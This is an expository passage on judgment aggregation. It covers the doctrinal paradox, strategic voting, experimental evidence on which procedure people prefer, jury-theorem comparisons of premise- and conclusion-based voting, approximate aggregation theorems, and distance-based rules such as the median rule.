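3. Suppose the rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which the same people accept r but the group's answers on r differ. Change the first profile into the second by replacing one member's judgment set at a time. Universal domain allows all the profiles along the way. At some step the group's answer on r changes, although the member whose judgments have just changed holds the same view of r as before. The group disagrees with this member either before or after the step. If the judgments that produce the disagreement are the member's honest ones, the member can correct the group's answer by submitting the other set.

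The theorem doesn't require the group's judgments to be consistent, so majority voting on every proposition is non-manipulable even when it produces a contradiction. If the group's judgments must also be consistent and complete, the dictatorship theorem applies. On a totally blocked agenda, a dictatorship is then the only non-manipulable rule that lets every proposition pass or fail depending on the votes. Dietrich and List compare this with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. Under that theorem, every voting rule that always picks a single winner from three or more possible winners either has a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for misstating their preferences.

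On less connected agendas, a group has more rules to choose from. The hiring committee's veto rule, for example, is independent and monotonic, so nobody can manipulate it.

People do not always want the group to adopt their honest opinions. In Dietrich and List's example, the owner of an oil company believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but wants a panel to deny it because the government will otherwise raise taxes on emissions. The owner might lie under any rule, even as a dictator. Non-manipulability removes incentives to lie only if people want the group's judgments to be as close as possible to their own.

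Premise-based voting gives people no reason to lie if they care only about the premises. Some deliberative democrats expect discussion to make people "reason-oriented" in this way, whereas economists often assume that people care about the outcome. Dietrich and List proved that "outcome-oriented" members, who care only about the conclusion, can never do better than to vote for every premise if they want the conclusion accepted and against every premise if they want it rejected. If all members vote like this, each premise gets as many votes as the conclusion would have received, so premise-based and conclusion-based voting have the same outcome.

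In the hiring committee, members 2 and 3 would each vote against both p and q. The committee would reject the candidate, as it would in a direct vote on p ∧ q. But it would also record that the candidate neither teaches well nor does good research, which nobody on the committee believes. If members care only about the outcome, voting on the premises doesn't change the decision, and the reasons on record may be false.

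A voter can also gain by lying in a sequential procedure. Suppose the minister who wants more money for health care and defence cares most about defence. After the government has ruled out a tax rise and approved the education budget, this minister can vote against health care in March to leave room for defence in April. List and Puppe also report Dietrich and List's proof that a sequential priority procedure is safe from strategic voting exactly when its result never depends on the order of the questions.

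Members can also conspire. Botan, Novaro and Endriss studied members who want to disagree with the group on as few propositions as possible, under rules that treat all propositions alike. They found that neither individuals nor pairs can manipulate independent and monotonic rules. For each answer a pair changes, at least one of them has to vote against their own opinion, and that person then disagrees with the new answer. The other gains at most one agreement, so they can't both reduce their disagreements with the group.

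Three people can bring the group's answers closer to their own opinions by agreeing to vote against some of those opinions. Suppose five members use majority voting on three unrelated questions. Two members think the answer to every question is yes, and each of the other three thinks it is yes for a different question and no for the rest. If everyone votes sincerely, each question passes by three votes to two, and each of these three disagrees with the group on two questions. If all three vote no on everything, every question fails and each of them disagrees with the group on only one.

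### Which procedure people prefer

The French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon tested which procedure people favour when the two give different results. *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* describes the first experiment, from 2007, in which 1,092 people read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new post. The employee had to be young and speak three languages. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both. The participants could favour separate votes on the two criteria, which would approve the move, or a single vote on whether the employee met both, which would reject it.

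Bonnefon varied two features of the story, and each participant read only one version. The post was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted. The second criterion was either speaking three languages or having strong experience in managing teams, which is harder to combine with youth. These are the percentages who preferred separate votes:

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
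| Post that nobody wanted | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted post | 50% | 52% |

The remaining participants either preferred the single vote or had no preference. People were more likely to favour separate votes when this helped the employee, and somewhat more likely when the criteria were hard to combine. Most participants found the single vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it. Perceived simplicity accounted for about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for whether the post was desirable and 0.5% for whether the criteria were easy to combine.

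This experiment compared different people, whereas two further experiments in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009; in print 2010) tested whether the same person would switch procedures. Participants saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated", along with an argument for each procedure, and decided whether the full description was true. After two short, unrelated tasks, they saw the same pattern of answers with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" instead. The second experiment replaced "and" with "or".

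| Description | Participants | Accepted the favourable description | Accepted the unfavourable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities ("and") | 260 | 61% | 45% |
| At least one quality ("or") | 244 | 57% | 44% |

With "and", only separate votes led to accepting the description, while with "or" only the single vote did. In both experiments, people were more willing to use whichever procedure favoured the employee, even though the pattern of votes was the same. Bonnefon suggests that they were trying to avoid the mistake that worried them more. It may seem worse to wrongly deny that someone is competent than to wrongly praise them, and worse to wrongly call someone incompetent than to overlook their incompetence. But he could not tell whether people did this deliberately. Participants' scores for kindness, fairness and enjoyment of thinking did not predict how strongly the wording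 affected them.

The later experiments reproduced the earlier effect with a stronger design, but everyone saw the favourable wording first, so the order may have contributed to the change. The participants were also judging other people's votes on paper and had no stake in the outcome. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, counted these two papers as the only direct experimental work on the question at the time. He added that many people in his pilot tests could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly when asked.

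Groups may still benefit from voting on the premises first. Bonnefon cites 1983 research that found juries worked more carefully and were more satisfied when they began with the facts than when they began with the verdict. In experiments published in 1991, Tatsuya Kameda encouraged mock juries to discuss a case in one of these two ways. People who disagreed with the group's decision accepted it more readily, and changed their minds more, if the group had discussed the separate issues first. These studies concern how groups discuss a case, though, and a jury that begins with the facts can still take its final vote on the verdict.

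## How often majorities contradict themselves and which procedure finds the truth, from 2005

For the hiring committee, premise-based and conclusion-based voting give different results exactly when majorities accept p and q but reject p ∧ q. The choice of procedure matters little if this is rare, but if it is common, the committee needs to know which procedure is more likely to reach the right answer.

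### The chance of a contradiction

Suppose each member independently picks one of the four consistent judgment sets with equal probability, an assumption social choice theorists call an "impartial culture". With three members, the six contradictory profiles have a combined probability of 6/64, or 9.4%.

In any group of odd size, p then wins a majority with probability ½, and so does q. The votes on p and q are independent, so both win with probability ¼. The group contradicts itself in these cases unless p ∧ q wins too:

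P(contradiction) = ¼ − P(a majority accepts p ∧ q).

With three members, the probability of a contradiction is 16/64 − 10/64 = 6/64. Each member accepts p ∧ q with probability only ¼, so a majority for it becomes very unlikely as the group grows, and the probability of a contradiction approaches 25%.

But an even spread of opinion is a special case. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the probability of a contradiction for other distributions, and published the final version in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. The first four columns below give each member's chance of holding each opinion, and the others give the chance that the group contradicts itself.

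| Both p and q | Only p | Only q | Neither | 3 members | 31 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9.4% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 9.8% | 29.5% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 9.7% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 11.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12.2% | 44.2% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
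| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 21.6% | 91.0% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

List proved that, as the group grows, the probability that its majorities contradict each other approaches 1 if each member is more likely than not to accept p, more likely than not to accept q, and less likely than not to accept both. It approaches 0 if any of these inequalities is reversed. This is because, by the law of large numbers, the share of a large group that holds each opinion is close to the probability that one member holds it, so the majorities become predictable.

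Tiny differences in opinion can therefore determine whether a very large group almost always or almost never contradicts itself. If every distribution is equally likely, p and q both exceed 50% in a quarter of them, and p ∧ q exceeds 50% in an eighth. So in an eighth of all distributions, p and q both exceed 50% but p ∧ q does not, and large groups are almost certain to contradict themselves.

Real votes provide little evidence of how often majorities contradict themselves. List cites a study by Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker of three environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters in the sample had voted for that combination. A separate vote on the combination would presumably have failed, contradicting the three results. But nobody held such a vote, and List calls the evidence anecdotal.

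### Condorcet's jury theorem

If the propositions are matters of fact, a group can also ask how likely its judgments are to be true. Condorcet answered this for a single proposition in 1785. His jury theorem makes two assumptions:

- Competence: each member judges the proposition correctly with the same probability r, which is more than ½ and less than 1. (Here r is a number, not a proposition.)
- Independence: whether one member is right has no effect on the chance that another is.

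Under these assumptions, the majority in an odd-sized group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If r is 0.6, the majority has a 65% chance of being right in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

List compares the members to tosses of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ten tosses may well produce more tails than heads, but a thousand almost certainly won't. The theorem also implies that if r is below ½, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

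Majority voting does much better here than a unanimity rule. The probability that ten members with r = 0.6 all accept a true proposition is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Requiring unanimity helps prevent a group from accepting false propositions, but it also means the group fails to accept most true ones.

### Two premises and a conclusion

Now suppose the members judge the premises p and q separately. Each member is right about each premise with probability r, and being right about one does not affect the chance of being right about the other.

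If both premises are true, a member accepts p ∧ q only by being right about both, which has probability r². This is below ½ whenever r is below √0.5, or about 0.707. Members can therefore be competent on both premises and still be more likely than not to get the conclusion wrong. By the reverse of the jury theorem, a large group that votes on the conclusion will then almost certainly reject it. If the group votes on the premises instead, it will almost certainly accept both and reach the right conclusion.

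If p is true and q is false, a member wrongly accepts the conclusion only by being right about p and wrong about q. That has probability r(1 − r), which is below ¼, so a vote on the conclusion does very well. These are the chances that each procedure reaches the right conclusion when r is 0.65:

| Members | Both premises true: vote on premises | Both premises true: vote on conclusion | One premise false: vote on premises | One premise false: vote on conclusion |
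|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 52% | 38% | 80% | 87% |
| 11 | 72% | 30% | 87% | 98% |
| 101 | over 99% | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |

The conclusion-based vote does well in the last column because a committee of 101 that voted this way would reject nearly every candidate, including 94% of those who teach well and do good research.

More premises make the problem worse. With k premises joined by "and", a member accepts a true conclusion with probability rᵏ, so r has to exceed the kth root of 0.5 for a large conclusion-based vote to succeed. This threshold is 0.79 for three premises, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. The same thresholds apply when "or" joins the premises, but a large conclusion-based vote then tends to go wrong when all the premises are false.

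Miyashita (2017), in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, generalises this to any conclusion that depends on the premises. Premise-based voting always succeeds in the limit if r is above ½. Conclusion-based voting does so exactly when a single member is more likely than not to reach the right conclusion, whichever premises are true. For example, "exactly one of p and q" meets this condition whenever r is above ½. A member judges it correctly by being right about both premises or wrong about both, which has probability r² + (1 − r)², and this is then also above ½.

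These results also suggest that contradictions may be more common than Condorcet's cycles. List shows that in a large electorate, cycles almost disappear if each voter is even slightly more likely to put the best option first than any other. But if each member of a large group is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong about p and about q, a contradiction is almost certain when both are true. The lack of known cycles in real elections fits this prediction, but the prediction applies only to members with limited competence. If r is above 0.707, or if either premise is false, contradictions disappear in large groups too.

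### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Suppose a candidate teaches well but does poor research, and the committee decides that the candidate teaches poorly but does good research. It correctly concludes that the candidate does not do both well, although it has misjudged both premises.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz therefore distinguished between reaching the truth for the right reasons and reaching it regardless of reasons. In papers that List discusses and in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), they found that premise-based voting is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, but conclusion-based voting is sometimes better at reaching it regardless of reasons.

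In List's explanation, a premise-based group is right for the right reasons if one majority is right about p and another, possibly different, majority is right about q. A conclusion-based group needs a single majority that is right about both. Whenever such a majority exists, both premise votes also go the right way, so the premise-based group is right for the right reasons whenever the conclusion-based group is.

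By this standard, it makes no difference which premises are true. A member is always right about both premises with probability r², so the two columns for true premises in the table above apply to every case. With 11 members and r = 0.65, the premise-based group is right for the right reasons 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the conclusion-based group.

Bovens and Rabinowicz's standard requires a correct view of both premises, which may be too strict when the right answer is no. If a candidate's research is poor, that alone is enough to deny that the candidate does both research and teaching well. A member who sees this but underrates the candidate's teaching has a good reason for the right conclusion, yet still counts as wrong under the standard.

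List thinks the choice of standard depends on one's view of democracy. Deliberative democrats will care about the right reasons, while others may care only about good outcomes.

### Wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection

If only the outcome matters, neither procedure is always better, because each tends towards a different mistake. Any majority that accepts p ∧ q also accepts both p and q. So a premise-based group accepts the conclusion whenever a conclusion-based group would, and sometimes when a conclusion-based group would reject it. It therefore makes more false acceptances and fewer false rejections.

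Miyashita proves that this pattern holds for all conclusions that join premises with "and", and reverses for those that use "or". For other conclusions, neither pattern need hold. In the Ostrogorski paradox, for example, where the conclusion is accepted when at least two of three issues are, either procedure can accept a conclusion that the other rejects.

He also works out when the two procedures can never disagree. Suppose the group uses one monotonic rule for every vote, the conclusion never becomes less likely to hold when another premise is true, and neither gives a fixed answer. Then the procedures always agree in only four situations:

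- One member decides every vote.
- The conclusion depends on only one premise.
- "And" joins the premises, and the group accepts a proposition only if everyone in a fixed subgroup does.
- "Or" joins the premises, and the group accepts a proposition if anyone in a fixed subgroup does.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, used a method from signal detection and medical testing to weigh the mistake of accepting a false conclusion against that of rejecting a true one. They calculated the probability of each. Their model assumes a committee of odd size, independent judgments and the same competence for every member and both premises. If the two mistakes have equal weight, premise-based voting is better than conclusion-based voting for every committee size and every level of competence above ½. With unequal weights, the better procedure depends on the weights and the members'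 competence.

In the table for r = 0.65, having three members vote on the premises instead of the conclusion reduces false rejections from 62% to 48%, but raises false acceptances from 13% to 20% when one premise is false. If it is equally likely that both premises are true and that only one is, voting on the conclusion is better only if a false acceptance is at least 1.9 times as bad as a false rejection. With 11 members, it has to be about four times as bad. A criminal court that would rather free several guilty people than convict one innocent person might therefore prefer to vote on the verdict.

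How often the conclusion is true matters in the same way. Suppose p and q are independent and each true half the time, so p ∧ q is true a quarter of the time. A panel of three with r = 0.65 then reaches the right conclusion 77% of the time by voting on the conclusion directly and 76% by voting on the premises. With 11 members, the figures are 81% and 86%.

Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise called the path-by-path rule. The group accepts p ∧ q if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. Suppose three of seven members accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q. The conclusion fails by four votes to three in a direct vote, but it passes under the path-by-path rule because three members accept both premises and only two reject each one. If instead one member accepts both premises and three accept each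 premise alone, premise-based voting accepts the conclusion and the path-by-path rule rejects it. With unequal weights, any of the three rules can be the best.

Alabert and Farré suggest that the doctrinal paradox can be considered "solved", in the sense that a group can use their method to work out which rule suits it. But the group would have to know how competent its members are and agree on how bad each mistake is. Alabert and Farré also assume that members vote honestly. Miyashita notes that Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) and de Clippel and Eliaz (2015) reached different conclusions by studying members who vote strategically.

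### When judgments are not independent

Members of a real committee read the same files and listen to each other, so their mistakes often coincide. The jury theorem still holds under some kinds of dependence, but not all. If one application in ten contains a forged reference that fools everybody, even a huge committee will be wrong about that premise at least a tenth of the time.

A member's judgments on the two premises can also depend on each other. A careful reader of the application may tend to get both right, and a careless one both wrong. List points out that this dependence makes contradictions much less likely. If every member is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree.

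Much weaker dependence can be enough in a large group. When both premises are true, a large conclusion-based vote also finds the truth if a member has more than a 50% chance of being right about both. With r = 0.65 and independent judgments, this chance is 42%. It passes 50% when the correlation between being right about p and being right about q exceeds about 0.34. The calculations by List and by Alabert and Farré therefore probably overstate the advantage of premise-based voting for groups in which some members are better informed than others.

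Miyashita's comparison of the two kinds of mistake holds for any correlation between members or between premises, because it follows from which votes pass.

Members may instead be good at judging different things. List describes a "distributed" premise-based procedure, in which each premise goes to a separate group of specialists. Suppose five members of a hiring committee judge only teaching, five others judge only research, and each is right 80% of the time. The probability that both majorities are right is then 89%. If eleven generalists with r = 0.65 vote on both premises, it is only 72%. Specialisation leaves fewer people voting on each premise, so it helps only if the specialists are sufficiently better than the generalists.

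### Rules that rarely fail

Under the impossibility theorems, failing in a single profile is enough to disqualify a rule. But a group might accept a rule that decides each proposition separately and contradicts itself once in a million votes. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, asked whether tolerating rare failures makes better rules possible. He had presented earlier versions in 2010.

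Nehama assumes an impartial culture and relaxes two conditions. A rule is δ-close to consistent if its result is consistent in at least a share 1 − δ of profiles. It is δ-close to independent if some fully independent rule gives the same result in at least a share 1 − δ of profiles. He proved that there is a constant C such that, for the hiring committee's agenda, n members and any ε above 0, every rule that meets both conditions with

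δ < Cε⁴/n²

has at least one of these defects:

- It accepts p in less than a share ε of profiles.
- It accepts q in less than a share ε of profiles.
- It gives the same result as an oligarchy in more than a share 1 − ε of profiles.

The oligarchies here accept a proposition only if everyone in a fixed subgroup does. So a rule that almost always works either is almost the same as a rule the exact theorems already allow or almost always rejects one of the premises.

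This result is weak for large groups because its bound contains n². If the group becomes ten times as large, the failure rate the theorem covers becomes a hundred times smaller. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a large group could have a rule that fails very rarely and isn't close to an oligarchy.

Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) showed in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* that if a group uses the same rule for p, q and p ∧ q and its answers are almost always consistent, the rule must be close to an oligarchy or a constant rule. For every ε above 0, there is a δ above 0, independent of group size, such that if the group's answer on p ∧ q matches its answers on p and q with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule differs from an oligarchy or a constant rule in at most a share ε of cases.

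The main idea is easiest to see in a later proof, from Chase, Filmus and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Polymorphisms*.

1. Suppose the group accepts p. About half of the members reject p. Let them choose their votes on q again at random.
2. These members reject p ∧ q whatever they think of q, so no vote on p ∧ q changes. The group's answer on p ∧ q therefore stays the same.
3. Since the group accepts p, it can be consistent only if its answer on q is the same as its answer on p ∧ q. So its answer on q should hardly ever change either.
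4. But if many members share influence and the result is not nearly fixed in advance, new votes from half the group will often change the answer on q. Under majority voting in a large group, this happens about a third of the time. The rule must therefore depend almost entirely on a few members, or give almost the same answer every time.
5. If only L members matter, there are just 4ᴸ combinations of their judgment sets, all equally likely. A rule that fails in any of them fails with probability at least 1/4ᴸ. A rule with a lower failure rate never fails, so the exact theorems apply to it.

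Chase and colleagues extended the result to every conclusion that depends on a fixed number of premises. They also found the highest rate of consistency possible for a rule that neither fixes its answers in advance nor gives a few members noticeable influence. For "and", the limit is about 81.5% of cases. Majority voting achieves 75% in a large group, and Filmus and colleagues had conjectured that no such rule could do better. A group can improve on majority voting by accepting p ∧ q when unusually many members support it, since both premises have then probably passed.

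*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) proves the most general theorem for yes-or-no questions. It covers every agenda and any distribution of opinion that gives each consistent judgment set a positive probability. Suppose the group decides each proposition separately and its members' opinions are drawn independently from that distribution. For every ε there is again a δ, independent of the group's size, such that the following holds. If the group contradicts itself with probability at most δ, then there is a rule that never contradicts itself and that differs from the group's rule on any given proposition with probability at most ε.

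The exactly consistent rule may need different formulas for different propositions. Alekseev and Filmus illustrate this with the agenda p, q, ¬(p ∧ q), and a group that applies one formula to all three. If at most 60% of the members accept a proposition, the group accepts it only if members 1 and 2 both do. If more than 60% accept it, either one's support is enough. In a large impartial culture, about half of the members accept each premise and three quarters accept ¬(p ∧ q), so the formula in effect requires both members' support for a premise but only one's for ¬(p ∧ q). This is the veto rule with members 1 and 2 as the oligarchs. The formula therefore almost never produces a contradiction, yet it isn't close to any single formula that is always consistent.

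These theorems are of little use for moderate failure rates. In Alekseev and Filmus's general proof, δ shrinks extremely fast as ε falls, at a rate that involves a tower of exponentials, so a committee cannot learn from the theorem whether an attractive rule could fail only 1% of the time. The proof is much more informative for agendas like p, q and "exactly one of p and q", because δ is then proportional to ε.

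The theorems also have to allow for rules that almost always give the same answer, even when a rule is required to follow unanimous opinions. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, describes a rule that follows the members when they all agree on a question and otherwise gives a fixed, consistent answer. In a large group with varied opinions, the members almost never all agree, so the rule almost never gives inconsistent answers. Filmus therefore requires each part of the rule to be far from constant. He also applies the approach to groups that sort objects into kinds by voting on whether each pair belongs together. If the results are almost always consistent, and there is no pair that the group almost always separates, its rule is close to an oligarchy.

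Nearly constant rules also explain why List's results do not conflict with these theorems. Contradictions disappear in a large group when, for example, each member accepts p with probability 51%, q with probability 49% and both with probability 24%. But majority voting then almost always accepts p and rejects both q and p ∧ q, so its outcome is nearly constant.

The theorems assume that members' opinions are independent, so they do not cover groups whose members respond to the same facts. Suppose a large hiring committee considers many candidates, some good and some bad, and each member judges each premise correctly with probability 0.8. A member is right about both premises with probability 0.64, so majorities will almost always be right about p, q and p ∧ q, and will almost never contradict each other. The results vary from candidate to candidate, and no small group controls them. The members'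 opinions are independent once the facts about a candidate are fixed, but across all the candidates they tend to agree.

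## Choosing the consistent judgments closest to the votes, from 2006

Premise-based voting requires a group to say which questions are premises, and sequential voting requires an order for the questions. Many agendas specify neither. A group can instead consider the whole agenda and choose the consistent judgment set that best fits the members' votes. Researchers were slow to study such rules. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, says that the field's first decade produced many impossibility theorems but very few rules. This may be partly because people outside courts tend to make complicated joint decisions by talking until they agree.

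Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) argue in *The Condorcet set* that inconsistent majorities seem to rule out majority voting mainly to people who refuse to give up independence. They are replying to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that majority rule is "theoretically confused" when no option beats all the others.

### Merging beliefs

Computer scientists had already studied a version of this problem called belief merging, which combines several sources of information, such as databases, sensors or experts, into one consistent set of beliefs. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez gave it its standard form around 2000. Each source supplies a consistent set of statements, and the merged result must satisfy an "integrity constraint". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the owners of a block of flats are considering a tennis court, a swimming pool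 and private parking. Building any two would raise the yearly charges. With this as the constraint, the merged result can never include two new facilities without the higher charges.

Many merging methods measure how far each permitted result is from each source, and then combine the distances. Minimising the sum favours the majority, while minimising the largest distance protects whoever would be least satisfied. Suppose three friends are deciding what to give a fourth. Two want to give a book and a dinner, and the other wants to give neither. Giving both presents minimises the sum, but giving just one minimises the largest distance, because each of the three then disagrees with the result about only one present.

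Belief merging needs no fixed agenda, and a source may leave questions open or even violate the constraint. In *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pigozzi (2006) applied belief merging to groups that vote on connected propositions, with the legal doctrine or the meaning of "and" as the constraint. Pigozzi argued that the paradox arises only when inconsistent results are allowed as candidates, so the group should choose the consistent result closest to the votes.

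### The median rule

The usual measure is the Hamming distance d(J, J′), the number of questions on which two judgment sets differ. The median rule chooses the consistent and complete judgment set J that minimises

d(J, J₁) + d(J, J₂) + … + d(J, Jₙ).

For rankings, this is the rule that the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, give an example with seven members, which fits the hiring committee's agenda:

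| Number of members | p | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| **Yes votes** | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

The majority's string, 110, is infeasible. These are the distances from the four feasible strings:

| Possible result | To the three with 111 | To the two with 100 | To the two with 010 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
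| 111 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 010 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 000 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

The median rule returns 111, so the committee accepts p ∧ q even though four of the seven members reject it.

A quicker way to find this result is to start from the infeasible string 110, which has a total of 7, and add the margin of each majority overruled. If the committee rejects p, for example, it disagrees with five members instead of two, which adds 3. To reach a consistent result, the median rule therefore overrules the majorities with the smallest combined margin. Here the majorities for p and q each have a margin of 3 and the majority against p ∧ q has a margin of 1, so the rule overrules the last one. In Guilbaud's example with 60 voters, x beats y by 6 votes, z beats x by 10 and y beats z by 24. The rule reverses the narrowest result and ranks the candidates yzx.

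In the original committee of three, each majority has a margin of 1. The totals are 4 for each of 111, 100 and 010, and 5 for 000, so the median rule ties the three members' own opinions.

### Other rules for the same votes

Miller and Osherson (2009), in *Methods for distance based judgment aggregation*, considered it a priority to find the right way of abandoning independence. They compared four methods, one of which generalises the median rule to other distances. With the Hamming distance, the other three work like this on the seven members' votes:

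- Endpoint chooses the consistent set closest to the majority's answers. The string 110 is one step from 111, 100 and 010, so these three tie.
- Full makes the fewest changes to the members' votes that will produce a consistent majority, while keeping each member consistent. Two changes are enough. One member can move from 100 to 111, which gives 111. Or both members with 100 can move to 000, which gives 010, and the members with 010 can do the same, which gives 100. This is another three-way tie.
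- Output also changes as few votes as possible, but the altered opinions need not be consistent. If one more member accepts p ∧ q, the result is 111.

Endpoint amounts to keeping a largest consistent subset of the majority's judgments. It produces a tie here because any two of the three judgments are consistent, and it ignores the size of each majority.

Another family of rules uses the sizes of the majorities. Under the ranked agenda rule, a group goes through the judgments from most to least supported and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The committee accepts p and q, with five votes each, and then skips ¬(p ∧ q), which has four. The result is 111.

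Dietrich's scoring rules give points to each judgment and choose the consistent set with the most points. Under his reversal scoring, a member's judgment earns one point for each answer the member would have to change to give it up and stay consistent. A member with 100 can give up p by moving to 000, which changes one answer, so p earns one point. Giving up ¬q means moving to 111 or 010, either of which changes two answers, so ¬q earns two points.

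| Member's opinion | Points for the view on p | Points for the view on q | Points for the view on p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the seven members, the totals are 22 for 111, 20 each for 100 and 010, and 16 for 000. But in the committee of three, 100 and 010 get 9 points each and 111 gets 8. Reversal scoring still ends in a tie there, but both tied results reject p ∧ q.

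### Where the rules disagree

Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018) show in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* that some of these rules can change a consistent majority result, even though all of them are meant for cases in which majority voting fails. They also checked whether each rule accepts every proposition that all members accept.

| Rule | Result for the seven members | Always keeps a consistent majority result? | Always accepts what all members accept? |
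|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 111 | yes | no |
| Largest consistent subset | tie of 111, 100, 010 | yes | no |
| Ranked agenda | 111 | yes | yes |
| Removing the fewest members | 111 | yes | yes |
| Changing the fewest votes (Full) | tie of 111, 100, 010 | yes | no |
| Reversal scoring | 111 | no | no |
| Minimising the largest distance | tie of 111, 100, 010 | no | no |

For rankings, reversal scoring is the same as the Borda count, in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose three voters rank the candidates xyz and two rank them yzx. Majorities prefer x to y, y to z and x to z, which gives the consistent ranking xyz. But y has 7 points and x has 6, so reversal scoring puts y first.

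Rules that keep the majority result whenever it is consistent can still disagree when the majorities conflict. In the next example, slightly simplified from Lang and colleagues, the group has 17 members. The letters r and s stand for two further propositions.

| Number of members | p ∧ r | p ∧ s | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
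| **Yes votes** | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| **Median rule** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Ranked agenda rule** | no | no | yes | no |

The ranked agenda rule accepts q and then rejects p ∧ q, which has 11 opponents. Those two judgments rule out p, so the rule has to overrule both 10-to-7 majorities. The median rule instead overrules the 11-to-6 majority, because its margin of 5 is smaller than the other two majorities' combined margin of 6. It isn't obvious which rule is better. The median rule sometimes overrules a larger majority to save several smaller ones, which the ranked agenda rule never does.

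### The case for the median rule

Nehring and Pivato (2019), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, start from the principle that larger majorities should take priority over smaller ones, which they call supermajority efficiency. It excludes a judgment set if another agrees with at least as many majorities of every minimum size, and with more for at least one minimum size. In the example with seven members, 111 and 100 each agree with two majorities. Both of the majorities that 111 agrees with have five votes, but one of those that 100 agrees with has only four, so the principle excludes 100. It does not choose between the two rules' results in the example with 17 members, because the ranked agenda rule's result agrees with more majorities of at least 11 votes and the median rule's result agrees with more majorities of at least 10.

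Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, add enough to single out one rule. They prove that the median rule is the only one that satisfies three axioms:

- Ensemble supermajority efficiency: the group respects supermajority efficiency even when it treats several separate decisions of the same kind as one large decision.
- Reinforcement: if two groups vote separately and have some results in common, the combined group chooses exactly those results.
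- Continuity: if a judgment set wins under vote shares that come ever closer to some limit, it also wins, or at least ties, at the limit. A small group that joins a very large one therefore cannot overturn a clear result.

The theorem assumes that no linear equation holds for every opinion members may submit. The hiring committee's agenda meets this condition. It would not if each member had to name exactly three of ten candidates, because each member's ten answers would always add up to three.

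Ensemble supermajority efficiency and continuity imply that the group scores each majority by some increasing function of its margin. Adding reinforcement implies that the score is proportional to the margin. If the group used the square of the margin instead, the majority of 11 to 6 would count for 25 and the two majorities of 10 to 7 would together count for 18, so the group would reach the same result as the ranked agenda rule.

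The argument thus depends on reinforcement, and Nehring and Pivato admit that the appeal of reinforcement varies with the group's purpose. If members want a compromise, the distance from each member's opinion measures how much that member has to concede. A result that minimises the total concession in two separate groups also minimises it in the combined group. But suppose the members are trying to find the truth, and one group is unanimous on a question that nearly splits the other. The combined group has a clear but not overwhelming majority, which is a different kind of evidence from either group's vote and might support a different conclusion. For this case Nehring and Pivato propose another axiom, which requires, roughly, that a change of opinion in one part of the group favour the same result whatever the rest of the group thinks. Together with continuity, this axiom implies reinforcement.

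Everaere and colleagues defend the median rule as a way to find the truth. Suppose each member is right about each question with the same probability r above ½, and all these judgments are independent. If a possible result agrees with c of the seven members' 21 answers, the probability of their votes, given that this result is true, is

rᶜ(1 − r)²¹⁻ᶜ.

This increases with c, so the median rule picks the result that makes the votes most likely. The votes agree with 111 in 13 places and with 100 in 11. If r is 0.65, the votes are about 3.4 times as likely if 111 is true as if 100 is. Everaere and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption that a member's answers to different questions are independent. A consistent member's answers to p and q determine their answer to p ∧ q.

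### Giving up independence

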